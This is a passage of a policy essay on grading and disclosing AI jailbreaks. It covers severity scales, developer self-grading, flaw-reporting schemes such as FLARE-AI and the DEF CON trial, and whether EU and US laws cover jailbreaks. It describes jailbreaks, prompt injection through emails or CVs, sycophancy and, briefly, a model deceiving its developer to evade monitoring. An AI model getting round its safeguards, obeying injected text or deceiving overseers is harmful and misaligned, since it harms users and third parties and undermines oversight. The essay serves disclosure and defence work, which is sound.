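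An organization that doesn't sell models should therefore choose the comparison tools. A testing body such as CAISI or AISI could publish a list every few months, with each tool's results on a common set of tasks. Attackers could use a detailed list to choose their tools, so the body might have to keep some results private. Even a list of only names and dates would prevent a developer from choosing a flattering comparison after seeing the jailbreak report.

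### Grading a technique from a safe demonstration

Anthropic's draft doesn't resolve whether an assessor should score a jailbreak's output or what the technique could produce. In the Log4Shell example, scoring the output makes the jailbreak CJS-0, because finding Log4Shell today is harmless. But the same technique might also make the model find vulnerabilities nobody knows about, so the jailbreak might be critical if the assessor scores what the technique could produce.

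Scoring a jailbreak only by the model's output would understate the danger of a technique that a researcher had demonstrated safely, for example on old or planted bugs. Microsoft's policy of rating incidents by their consequences has the same problem.

Assessors can estimate what else the technique would unlock by testing the model without its safeguards. This works only if jailbreaking doesn't make the model much less capable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of varying ability and measured how well the jailbroken models did on five benchmarks. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its performance on average, but more capable models lost less, and they lost almost nothing under the most advanced jailbreaks.

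For the strongest models, the abilities of the unguarded model are a reasonable estimate of what a good jailbreak could give an attacker. This estimate is an upper limit, because a narrow technique won't reach all of those abilities and a clumsy one can make the answers worse. For example, two of the attacks on Anthropic's earlier classifiers greatly reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on science questions. The developer can refine the estimate by running the reported technique on hard tasks in a controlled setting, so the researcher doesn't have to produce anything dangerous to show that the report deserves attention.

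The draft scale is unclear about whether an assessor should score the output or the technique, so it might not have settled the dispute over Fable 5. Based on Anthropic's comparison, the findings in Amazon's report would have scored little or nothing for capability gain, but an official who feared Mythos-level abilities would have wanted the technique scored.

### Can developers grade themselves?

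Developers have some advantages in grading jailbreaks. They can test a jailbreak without breaking anyone's terms of use, compare the model with and without its safeguards, and search their records for other people using the same method. Software vendors also often score their own vulnerabilities under CVSS.

Outsiders can check a software vendor's score. For example, anyone can compare the ratings behind Microsoft's score for EchoLeak with those behind the National Vulnerability Database's score. Microsoft's score was the higher of the two, so self-interest evidently doesn't always lead vendors to give low scores. But nobody routinely provides a second score for jailbreaks of hosted models. A second scorer would need the details of the technique, permission to test the model and an agreed baseline.

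A developer has a lot to lose from a high score, which could lead to bad publicity or, as in the Fable 5 case, a government order. The score may also determine what the company has to do. For the most severe class of jailbreak, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, and it says it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. If the company itself decides what is severe, a lower score also releases it from that promise. The classification of every early Fable 5 jailbreak as minor may well have been correct, but the party that made it also benefited most from it.

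Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even when an established outside tester such as FAR.AI reports findings, developers listen but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act. FAR.AI is a party to these disputes, so its account is one-sided. Some of the developers' objections may have been justified, but without an agreed scale or a neutral assessor, nobody outside the disputes can tell.

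The problem extends beyond jailbreaks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch a safety standards organisation by early 2027, without government oversight. Such a body could help by stopping one company from grading more generously than the rest, but all its founders would share an interest in a lenient scale.

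Independent measurements, such as FAR.AI's estimates of attack costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, can replace some of the developer's judgement. Gray Swan publishes results for each new model and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Both organisations grade models rather than individual jailbreaks, but they could apply similar tests to a single technique. The number of attempts the technique needs to succeed would help score ease of weaponization, and the cost of finding it from known components would help score discoverability.

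A reasonable compromise would be for the developer and the person who reported the jailbreak each to score it on every axis, with reasons. If their scores differed by more than one level, an outside body with access to the model would decide. Because this might take too long when a jailbreak is dangerous, the developer could act on the higher score in the meantime and relax its measures if the outside body agreed with the lower one. An unnecessary response might block users' harmless requests for a while, so the outside body would need a short deadline.

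### Is a single number enough?

Security specialists have warned for years against relying too heavily on CVSS scores. The score describes how bad a vulnerability could be, but many organisations use it to decide what to fix first, even though the urgency of a fix also depends on whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability and what the affected system does. A score can also look more exact than it is, because it is calculated from an assessor's choices between labels such as "low" and "high".

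US government practice changed partly for these reasons. In 2019 the cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies 15 days to fix critical vulnerabilities in systems reachable from the internet, and 30 days to fix high-severity ones. In 2021 it added a list of vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be using, with deadlines that didn't depend on the CVSS score. In 2022 it published its own version of SSVC, in which an analyst arrives at a recommended action rather than a score by considering whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much it could harm the organisation's work or the public.

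The CJS scale has some of the same weaknesses as CVSS. It too adds up several judgements to produce one level. None of its four axes records whether attackers are already using the jailbreak, although Anthropic includes active use against power grids or banks in its example of the most severe class. A jailbreak that criminals are already using could therefore get the same calculated level as one that only a researcher has tried, if both are public.

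Resilient Cyber recommends that designers of jailbreak scales learn from CVSS, SSVC and EPSS. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a software vulnerability in the near future. It would be hard to copy at the moment because it relies on records of attacks on very many catalogued vulnerabilities. Jailbreaks have no comparable catalogue, and most of the evidence of their use is in developers' private logs.

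SSVC is easier to adapt, but replacing a number with a set of questions isn't enough. When Mansour Bahar and Wazan applied SSVC to their 56 attacks, 47 came out as "immediate", the most urgent category, which gives a developer little help in deciding which of those to handle first. Many of the answers were the same for nearly every attack. Researchers had already shown that 53 of the 56 worked, so asking whether a demonstration existed did little to distinguish them. A version for jailbreaks would need questions whose answers vary more between attacks, such as how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools.

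Anthropic admits that any way of scoring jailbreaks will be imperfect, but argues that a rough common measure is better than none. The confusion in June supports that argument. An official who has to brief a minister in an hour can use a single level such as "medium" more easily than four axes and a list of comparison tools. Summarizing with a level does little harm if the assessor also publishes the axis scores, the baseline and the date, just as CVSS scores come with the ratings that produced them.

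The people who use the score also have different decisions to make. The developer must decide whether to block the technique immediately or in the next update. A company with a product built on the model may need to know only whether to add a filter. A government considering a recall needs to know how quickly the developer could block the jailbreak and how much the recall would hurt people who use the model for defence. In Anthropic's draft, the lack of a quick fix may raise the level, but the level doesn't account for the harm of withdrawing the model, so even an accurate CJS-4 rating would not be enough to justify a recall.

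## Should AI models have a separate system for reporting flaws?

A severity scale is useful only once somebody has accepted a report, and many AI companies have no way to accept one. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* and found that 36% offered no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Some reformers want a system for reporting "flaws", a wider category than vulnerabilities. Others would keep the usual disclosure practices but create special rules or programmes for jailbreaks. It would be best to have a single place to send every report, and then to handle problems that an attacker can exploit separately from those that involve no attacker.

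### Judging a model by its documentation

Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, define a flaw as any unexpected model behavior outside the "intent and scope" its developer has set out. The intent is what the developer says the model is for. The scope sets limits and lists known problems that the developer can't or won't fix within a year. For example, one developer might promise in its documentation that its image generator makes pictures that are safe for children and free of demographic bias. Another might state that its language model has no protections and that prompt injection is out of scope.

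Cattell and colleagues give two main reasons why "vulnerability" is too narrow. First, the CVE definition they quote requires a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, and many important reports, especially those about bias, describe no such loss. The current CVE definition also covers violations of a security policy, but a hiring model that favours one group wouldn't normally violate one.

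The second reason is that people expect models to make mistakes. If a spam filter misses one email, the developer learns very little from a report, and even after thousands of missed emails, the developer may only need to add some training data. But a repeatable way to get around the filter is worth reporting. Cattell and colleagues accept that a few failures are so serious that one occurrence is enough to justify a report.

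In their scheme, the person reporting a flaw identifies themselves, the vendor and the system. They describe the flaw, say whether it is a one-off or systematic error, and explain how it contradicts the documentation. They also include sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The developer checks that the samples support the claim, then decides whether the behaviour violates the stated intent and scope.

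A reporter who disagrees with the decision can appeal to an independent panel. This matters most when the developer says the samples are unrepresentative, because often only the developer has the data to show it. The panel can ask for that data and examine it in confidence. After a report is accepted, the system keeps the samples and periodically runs them again, in case the problem returns in a later version of the model. Retesting would be useful for jailbreaks too, since old ones sometimes work on new models.

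The main weakness of this definition is that the developer writes the documentation, so a company that promises little will have few reportable flaws. Cattell and colleagues accept that the same behaviour may be reportable in one model and not in another, and contrast Meta's Llama 2, which had extensive documentation, with an early Mistral model intended as a base for other systems. To limit the problem, they would include any sufficiently common use of a model, even if the developer had never mentioned it, but they do not specify how common the use would have to be.

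### The trial at DEF CON

The organisers of a contest at the DEF CON security conference tried out this framework in August 2024. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with a separate filter called WildGuard. They submitted 200 reports in two days and earned $7,400 in rewards.

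A panel that included OLMo's developers sent most reports back at the first stage of review, most often because a report gave one example of a known type of failure without showing that the failure was systematic. To keep participants motivated, the panel introduced $50 rewards for interesting single prompts, alongside $500 for systematic failures. Participants submitted so many individual jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. One security engineer who had relied on these jailbreaks was frustrated by the change, but went on to demonstrate systematic failures and earned $2,350 in total.

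Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The documentation could be read as supporting giving legal advice, so the panel accepted the report and changed the documentation to rule out that use. McGregor and colleagues argue that this change makes responsible users much less likely to repeat two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases a chatbot had made up.

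Disclaiming a use in the documentation is a weak remedy even for legal advice, because many users never read the documentation. It doesn't remedy a jailbreak at all, because someone who wants help with a weapon won't stop after reading that the model isn't meant for weapons work. A flaw-reporting system therefore needs a rule that a developer can't resolve a report about a dangerous capability just by disclaiming the safeguard.

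The trial is also hard to generalise from because its organisers deliberately made the documentation's claims too ambitious for any model to meet, so that participants would have plenty to report. They would have much less to report with a cautious company's documentation.

### A wider definition and a shared form

In 2025, more than 30 researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT published a proposal called *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Under the scheme described in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, AI companies would let outsiders probe their models and give them a way to disclose flaws publicly. *FLARE-AI*, by Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using an AI system. This definition draws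 partly on the 2025 proposal.

This is very close to the second part of the CVE definition of a vulnerability, except that the policy no longer has to be about security. Because the policy can be implicit, a developer can't avoid reports by leaving a promise out of its documentation. But people then have to agree on what the implicit policy is. Nearly everyone would agree that a chatbot shouldn't help make nerve agents, but it would be much harder to agree on what counts as political bias.

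FLARE-AI is also the name of a reporting tool that the researchers built after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. They first compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. A researcher whose jailbreak worked on several companies' models might have to complete a different form for each company.

The tool starts with three yes-or-no questions:

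- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the tool rejects the report and directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. The other two answers determine which kind of report the tool produces. For example, it would produce a vulnerability report for a jailbreak that nobody has misused yet, and a real-world incident report for invented legal citations that had already harmed a client. The reporter can describe what happened without first deciding whether a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

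The six required fields include the system affected, a description of the flaw and its impact. Optional fields include how to reproduce the flaw, which policy it violates and whether it is already public. Developers told the researchers that a model's name is often not enough to act on. They also need to know the version and how the reporter accessed it, since the same model may be available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products.

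The tool then suggests recipients, and the reporter chooses among them or downloads the report to send themselves. One possible recipient is CERT/CC. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that these reports enter VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate software vulnerabilities. CERT/CC's experts review each report with a specialist AI team and contact the affected companies if it seems justified. They can also issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes.

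A report could therefore start as a "flaw" and end up in the main vulnerability catalogue. But filing it as a flaw first doesn't change the CVE rules, and CERT/CC's 2025 note on two jailbreaks listed no CVE numbers for them.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests distributing reports differently, by letting recipients subscribe to tags. Meta, for instance, could receive every report about Llama 3.3, and a government agency could receive every report about cybersecurity. This would help when the reporter doesn't know who needs the information.

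FLARE-AI is still at an early stage. It was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) announced it on 1 July in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. The researchers have tested prototypes with people who find flaws, but haven't yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. A company that receives a report can still ignore it.

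### Transluce's division of jailbreaks

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses both categories and draws the line between them inside jailbreaks. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, says that a security vulnerability must be reproducible and meet three conditions:

1. It is clearly defined and widely agreed to be undesirable.
2. Malicious actors could exploit it to cause concrete harm in the near term, and it would give them meaningful help.
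3. A specific technical fix exists and is feasible.

Transluce expects only a small minority of safeguard weaknesses to qualify. Those that do include weaknesses related to high-priority dangers, such as offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and broad weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks. Transluce generally tells the developer first. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally publishes within 60 days of telling the developer, unless the two agree on a longer delay and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem.

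Most other problems with a model's behaviour or safeguards are "behavioral flaws", such as manipulation, hate speech and sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily). Transluce decides case by case whether to disclose these flaws and whether to warn the developer first. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would protect the public or keep people from choosing a safer product.

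The three conditions give uncertain answers for some of the jailbreaks that matter most.

| Example | Widely agreed to be undesirable? | Meaningful help to malicious actors? | Feasible fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A universal jailbreak of a hosted model that produces guidance on a chemical weapon | Yes | Yes, if the guidance works | Probably, but developers disagree |
| The technique that Amazon reported in Claude Fable 5 | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, as it turned out |
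| A universal jailbreak of an open-weight model | Yes | Possibly little, if versions without refusals are available | Not for copies people already have |

The first example resembles the jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in 2025. Even this seemingly clear case of a security vulnerability could be classified differently depending on what the developer can feasibly fix. A developer with a good classifier could probably retrain it to block the technique, while a developer without one might need months to build one. The same jailbreak could be a security vulnerability in the first company's model and a behavioural flaw in the second's, because the second company had prepared less well. An outside evaluator may also be unable to tell which fixes are feasible for a developer.

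The Fable 5 technique concerned cybersecurity, which is a priority under the policy. Anthropic blocked it, though nobody could have been sure that was possible when the report arrived. But the policy doesn't specify how much help to an attacker is "meaningful", or which existing tools to compare the technique with. An evaluator could therefore defend either Anthropic's classification or the government's.

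The policy is inconsistent about the open-weight example. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as an example of a security vulnerability, but this jailbreak fails the third condition because nobody can update every copy of the model. Under a strict reading, it would be a behavioural flaw. Transluce could still protect the public by withholding details, since it makes an exception for information that would mainly help attackers, especially when a flaw can't feasibly be patched.

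A weakness that nobody can fix is still a security problem. Under the CVE rules, an authority should assign a number whether or not a fix exists. Transluce's third condition makes more sense as a rule about timing, because keeping a problem secret for 60 days helps most when the developer can use that time to fix it. An evaluator could therefore classify a jailbreak by the harm an attacker could do with it, and consider the available fixes when deciding how long to keep it secret and how much to publish.

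Under another exception, Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that don't offer researchers a safe harbour, or that have a record of retaliating against them. This gives companies a reason to treat researchers better. But the company's users, who have no control over its policies, could learn of a serious jailbreak at the same time as attackers.

### Programmes just for safeguard bypasses

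The UK AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), written with the NCSC, examines how far vulnerability disclosure can be adapted to "safeguard bypasses", a term that avoids the argument over labels. This category is narrower than "flaw" because it leaves out bias and ordinary mistakes, but unlike Transluce's security category, it doesn't exclude minor jailbreaks.

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises the argument that AI developers could use outside reports to find weaknesses that remain in their safeguards after release, as software companies do with their products. Such programmes might also encourage researchers to report bypasses responsibly and give them somewhere to practise their skills. The two agencies recommend that developers clearly define what counts as a success and deal with known weaknesses before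 inviting reports, and that each report be easy to track and reproduce.

The agencies also warn that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work, and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the agencies want developers to have mature security management before starting a programme, because they may otherwise mishandle the reports. This is a good reason to build on existing security teams, since a new flaw office would have to learn how to protect confidential reports, reproduce attacks and negotiate publication dates.

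The NCSC and AISI left several questions open, including how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how to handle attacks that transfer between models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse for both tasks. It would accept jailbreak reports year-round, check who submitted them, and grade each one by a common standard with help from specialists in fields such as biology. It would then notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo.

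After the embargo, researchers could publish their work with credit and receive a reward funded by the developers. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the developer took to fix them. FLARE-AI, by contrast, only helps prepare and forward a report, and leaves the recipients to decide how serious the problem is.

The proposal is partly a response to the non-disclosure agreements in existing bounty programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the terms of Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, which forbid participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without consent. OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. It is unclear whether a participant in either programme could warn another company that its model had the same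 weakness. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks has no such agreement and explicitly allows researchers to tell other affected companies.

Some secrecy is justified, since a prompt that gets a model to give weapons instructions can do harm as soon as it is public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs secret, but allow researchers to describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They would also allow researchers to report to governments and other affected developers.

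If developers paid for a clearinghouse's rewards, they could threaten to withdraw when they disliked its grades. Its collection of unpatched jailbreaks would also attract thieves. FLARE-AI reduces the risk of theft by not storing reports centrally, but a clearinghouse that grades jailbreaks and coordinates fixes would have to keep some details about them.

### One system or two?

The strongest practical argument for two systems is that a single system could overwhelm security staff. At DEF CON, a $50 reward drew more jailbreak reports than the panel wanted. Security researchers consulted about FLARE-AI warned that people could submit many versions of the same report with slightly different prompts, and suggested software that recognises similar reports. A public system would also attract complaints from people who disliked an answer. Staff sorting through all these reports might miss a serious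 jailbreak.

Requiring more evidence would reduce the number of reports, but the amount required should depend on the problem. One biased answer proves little, so a report about bias should include enough samples to show a pattern and explain how the reporter chose them. The same rule would be dangerous for a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions, because the reporter would have to generate more forbidden material while the jailbreak still worked. In that case, one reproducible example should be enough for the developer to start investigating.

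Separate reporting systems would also create a problem because reporters often can't tell what caused a failure. At DEF CON, the organisers discovered while processing reports that they had connected the WildGuard filter to OLMo in a more permissive way than they expected. When the filter detected a harmful request, it told OLMo to refuse instead of inserting a refusal itself. Participants couldn't see this, so the model seemed easy to jailbreak. A separate flaw team with no access to the system's engineers might have tried to retrain the model, when changing how the filter was connected would have been the better fix.

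Separate systems would also let each team reject a difficult report as the other's responsibility. DeepSeek told CERT/CC that an attack was a jailbreak and not a vulnerability, which shows how easily people can argue about the category instead of deciding what to do. If all reports arrive through one channel, the developer has the report before anyone argues about its category. The dispute can still delay a fix, but the report is less likely to get lost.

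The word "vulnerability" can also have legal advantages that "flaw" doesn't. Longpre and colleagues mention exemptions in US copyright law for security research, and European rules that require software manufacturers to have a process for disclosing vulnerabilities. If everyone called jailbreaks flaws, researchers and the public might lose some of the benefit of such rules. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, the 2025 proposal by Longpre's group sought to extend legal protections to research on AI safety and trustworthiness, which suggests that the group didn't think existing protections were enough. Until the law is clearer, people should be able to label a jailbreak as both a flaw and a vulnerability when they report it.

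Flaws that involve no attacker need different treatment once they are reported. If a chatbot flatters people into bad decisions, or a hiring model treats one group unfairly, there may be no attacker to keep the information from, and an embargo prevents users from protecting themselves. Cattell and colleagues think a developer deserves a chance to correct a newly discovered bias, but that the people affected also need to know about it so they can change how they use the model. A short notice period would allow for both, and the developer should have to justify any extension.

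The severity of these problems is also hard to rate on a scale built for jailbreaks. Sycophancy gives an attacker no new capability, so it would score zero for capability gain. Yet academic researchers told the FLARE-AI team that sycophancy can seem minor for each person and still be severe across a society. The team responded by asking for separate ratings of harm to individuals and to society.

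People who assess the reports also need different expertise. McGregor and colleagues needed legal specialists to judge some submissions at DEF CON, even though most participants had similar backgrounds in hacking. A security analyst can check whether a technique gets past a classifier, but is unlikely to know whether a chatbot's advice to a depressed teenager is dangerous.

A coordinator running a single system could therefore sort reports by asking whether an attacker could use the problem to cause harm that a safeguard was meant to prevent. If so, the report would go to a security team and stay under embargo for a period based on how soon a fix is possible. Other reports would go to specialists in the kind of harm involved and would, by default, be published sooner. Some reports would need both teams, such as one about a chatbot that manipulates users on its own but that a fraudster could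 also exploit. A team that received the wrong kind of report should have to forward it and tell the reporter, so that nobody could close a case just by disputing how it was classified.

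## Do laws on vulnerabilities and AI incidents cover jailbreaks?

Researchers have proposed voluntary systems for reporting flaws, but some laws already require companies to report vulnerabilities or AI incidents. None of the main laws in the European Union and the United States mentions jailbreaks by name. They may require a developer to report a jailbreak that someone has used in a serious attack, but they don't require anyone to report one that a researcher has found and nobody has misused, however dangerous it is.

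Two hypothetical cases show the difference. In the first, an attacker uses a universal jailbreak of a hosted model to break into a European electricity company's network. The attack cuts power for an afternoon and causes €20 million in damage, but nobody is hurt. In the second, a researcher finds the same jailbreak and reports it to the developer, and nobody ever uses it.

### The EU's definition of a vulnerability

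The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware supplied commercially in the EU. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" in such a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A gap in a model's safeguards is a weakness. Unlike the CVE definition, the Act's definition doesn't mention a security policy or any loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability.

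The harder term is "cyber threat", which comes from a 2019 EU law. It means anything that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm network and information systems, their users "and other persons". Using a jailbroken model to break into networks is clearly a cyber threat. It is less clear whether the term covers using one to get instructions for a nerve agent, because the victims would be "other persons" but the harm wouldn't reach them through a network. A court could decide that harm to other persons is enough, or that a cyber threat has to involve a computer system, in which case the act would cover jailbreaks for hacking but not those for chemical weapons.

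A manufacturer has to report a vulnerability only if it is "actively exploited", which means there is reliable evidence that someone malicious has used it against a system without the owner's permission. The developer of a hosted model owns the system and lets the attacker use the model but not bypass its safeguards, so the attacker arguably lacks permission. Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded copy on their own computer owns the system, so this would not count as active exploitation.

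Manufacturers must also report severe incidents. These include events that harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, and events that lead to malicious code running on the network of one of the product's users. The second kind doesn't cover the electricity company's case, because the company is not a user of the model. An email that hijacks an office assistant and steals files fits the first kind much better. The assistant's manufacturer might therefore have to report it even if people disagreed about whether prompt injection is a vulnerability.

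### Whether a hosted model is a product

The European Commission adopted guidance on the EU Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. According to *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the act covers software that users receive and run themselves, while software that users access remotely "regularly falls outside". The act therefore probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

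However, the act also covers remote processing that a product needs for one of its functions, if the manufacturer is responsible for that processing. The European Union gives the example of a mobile app that relies on a service developed by the app's manufacturer. A developer's phone app or desktop coding tool is of little use without the developer's model, so the act would seem to cover the model as part of the app. If the same model also serves the developer's website, the developer would have a weak case for arguing that an attack through the website falls outside the act, because the app contains the same weakness.

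The result is different when a bank builds an app on another company's model, because the act excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the responsibility of the app's manufacturer. A separate EU law, NIS 2, covers the security of cloud services.

An open-weight model looks more like an ordinary product, because people download it and run it themselves. But the act counts free and open-source software as on the market only if its supplier makes money from it, for example by using it to sell other services. It is also unclear which open-weight models qualify as open-source software. The act's definition requires openly shared source code, but many developers publish a model's parameters without the code or data they used to train it.

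The act's reporting duty applies to products already on the market and continues after support ends, according to Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm. If the act covers open-weight models, a developer could therefore have to report attacks on an old model even though it can't update the copies people have downloaded.

The Commission's guidance isn't legally binding, and Orrick says that more may follow on how the act fits with the EU's AI Act.

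### Twenty-four hours to report

The reporting duty took effect on 11 September 2026, although most of the act applies only from 11 December 2027. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs a single platform for the reports. Markovic (2026) reported in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that the platform was live by 14 September.

If the act covers the jailbreak in the first case, the model's developer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware that someone has exploited it. Within 72 hours, the developer must send a fuller notification that covers the general nature of the weakness and the exploit, and anything users can do to protect themselves. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains that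 the platform sends each notification to ENISA and to the national computer emergency teams concerned. The developer must also tell affected users.

The 24 hours may start weeks after a developer first sees a suspicious conversation in its logs. Orrick reports that the Commission interprets "becoming aware" in the same way as in data protection law, where it means having a reasonable degree of certainty. The developer may not have that certainty until it learns that the user attacked an electricity company.

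In the second case the developer does not have to report anything, because a good-faith researcher is not a malicious actor. The researcher or the developer may still notify a national team or ENISA voluntarily, and Addleshaw Goddard suggests that companies consider doing so when they are unsure how to classify an event.

### The AI Act and its code of practice

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. The attacks that developers should defend against, where appropriate, include inputs designed to make a model err. This fits the case of a job applicant who hides instructions in a CV very well, since the act classes AI systems for screening applicants as high-risk. Jailbreaks fit less well because the attacker is usually an authorised user, and a general chatbot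 is high-risk only if someone uses it for one of the purposes the act lists.

A high-risk AI system covered by the EU's Cyber Resilience Act can satisfy the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act through documented compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act's own requirements. At least in this area, EU law treats resistance to adversarial inputs as part of cybersecurity.

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having "systemic risk", to ensure adequate cybersecurity for those models. According to the act's introductory recitals, this protection should take account of the "circumvention of safety measures", alongside model theft and unauthorised access. That is probably the clearest support in any of these laws for calling a jailbreak a security problem, although recitals only help to interpret a law and don't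 create duties. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply, instead gives jailbreaking as an example of the pressure that *safety* measures must withstand. Its security measures mainly cover threats such as model theft.

Developers of these models must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

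- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The word "indirectly" matters for jailbreaks because the harm is usually done by a criminal who uses the model's answer. The power cut in the first case was serious, but it ended the same day, so the developer could dispute that it was irreversible. Whether €20 million of losses counts as serious harm to property may depend on how much of it was physical damage.

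The code of practice is clearer for companies that have signed it. They promise to send an initial report within two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The code gives cyberattacks as an example of a cybersecurity breach, so a signatory should probably report the first case within five days of learning that its model was involved. These duties apply to hosted models, which the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover.

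The second case isn't a serious incident, since it harmed nobody. A universal jailbreak would still be evidence that the safeguards were weaker than the developer had thought, and the developer would have to account for this when assessing and reducing the model's risks.

### The American clearinghouse

The executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the Treasury and other departments to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates scanning for "software vulnerabilities", confirms them and helps distribute patches. The order doesn't define "software vulnerability". Participation is voluntary, and companies have no reporting duties or deadlines.

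A model is software, so the term could include a weakness that allows a jailbreak. But scanning and distributing patches are ways of handling ordinary bugs, and the developer of a hosted model has no patch to distribute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thinks the order may be meant to have participants use AI tools to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. In the first case, the clearinghouse would more naturally handle the bugs that let the attacker into the electricity company's network, if the same software was used in the United States.

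The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse in July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it had already begun taking in vulnerabilities. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative* points out that the clearinghouse wasn't open to the public and that how it would work was still unclear. The researcher in the second case might therefore have no way to submit a report.

On 30 June, the day the government lifted its export controls on Fable 5, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards with them for testing. It also promised to take part in the clearinghouse. The two promises are separate, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would send jailbreak reports to the clearinghouse or to another agency. Anthropic set no deadline and didn't define "significant". The promise to notify the government could cover both cases,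 but it binds only Anthropic.

The vulnerability label also affects whether a jailbreak can appear on CISA's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024) compares this category with the EU's "actively exploited" vulnerabilities. CISA lists a vulnerability only if it has a CVE number. Most jailbreaks don't have one, so they can't be listed even if criminals use them regularly.

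### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold doesn't depend on what a model can do, so a very capable model trained with less computing power would fall outside it. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
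2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A jailbreak doesn't give the attacker access to the model's parameters, so the first kind doesn't apply. The fourth doesn't either, because in a jailbreak a user deceives the model. The law is unclear on whether the third applies. If a user jailbreaks an agent and directs it to hurt someone, the developer has lost control in one sense, but the user has control.

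That leaves catastrophic risk, for which the California State Assembly's analysis gives a threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The enacted law also counts serious injuries towards the 50, and the harm must come from a single incident. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarises the qualifying types as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, "autonomous crime" and loss of control.

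The first case falls far below the threshold. Even if the damage reached $2 billion, it might not be a critical safety incident, because the law counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and an attacker who jailbreaks a model may supervise it closely. The oversight condition doesn't apply to weapons. If a jailbroken model gave expert-level help with a chemical weapon that seriously injured 60 people, its developer would have to report it.

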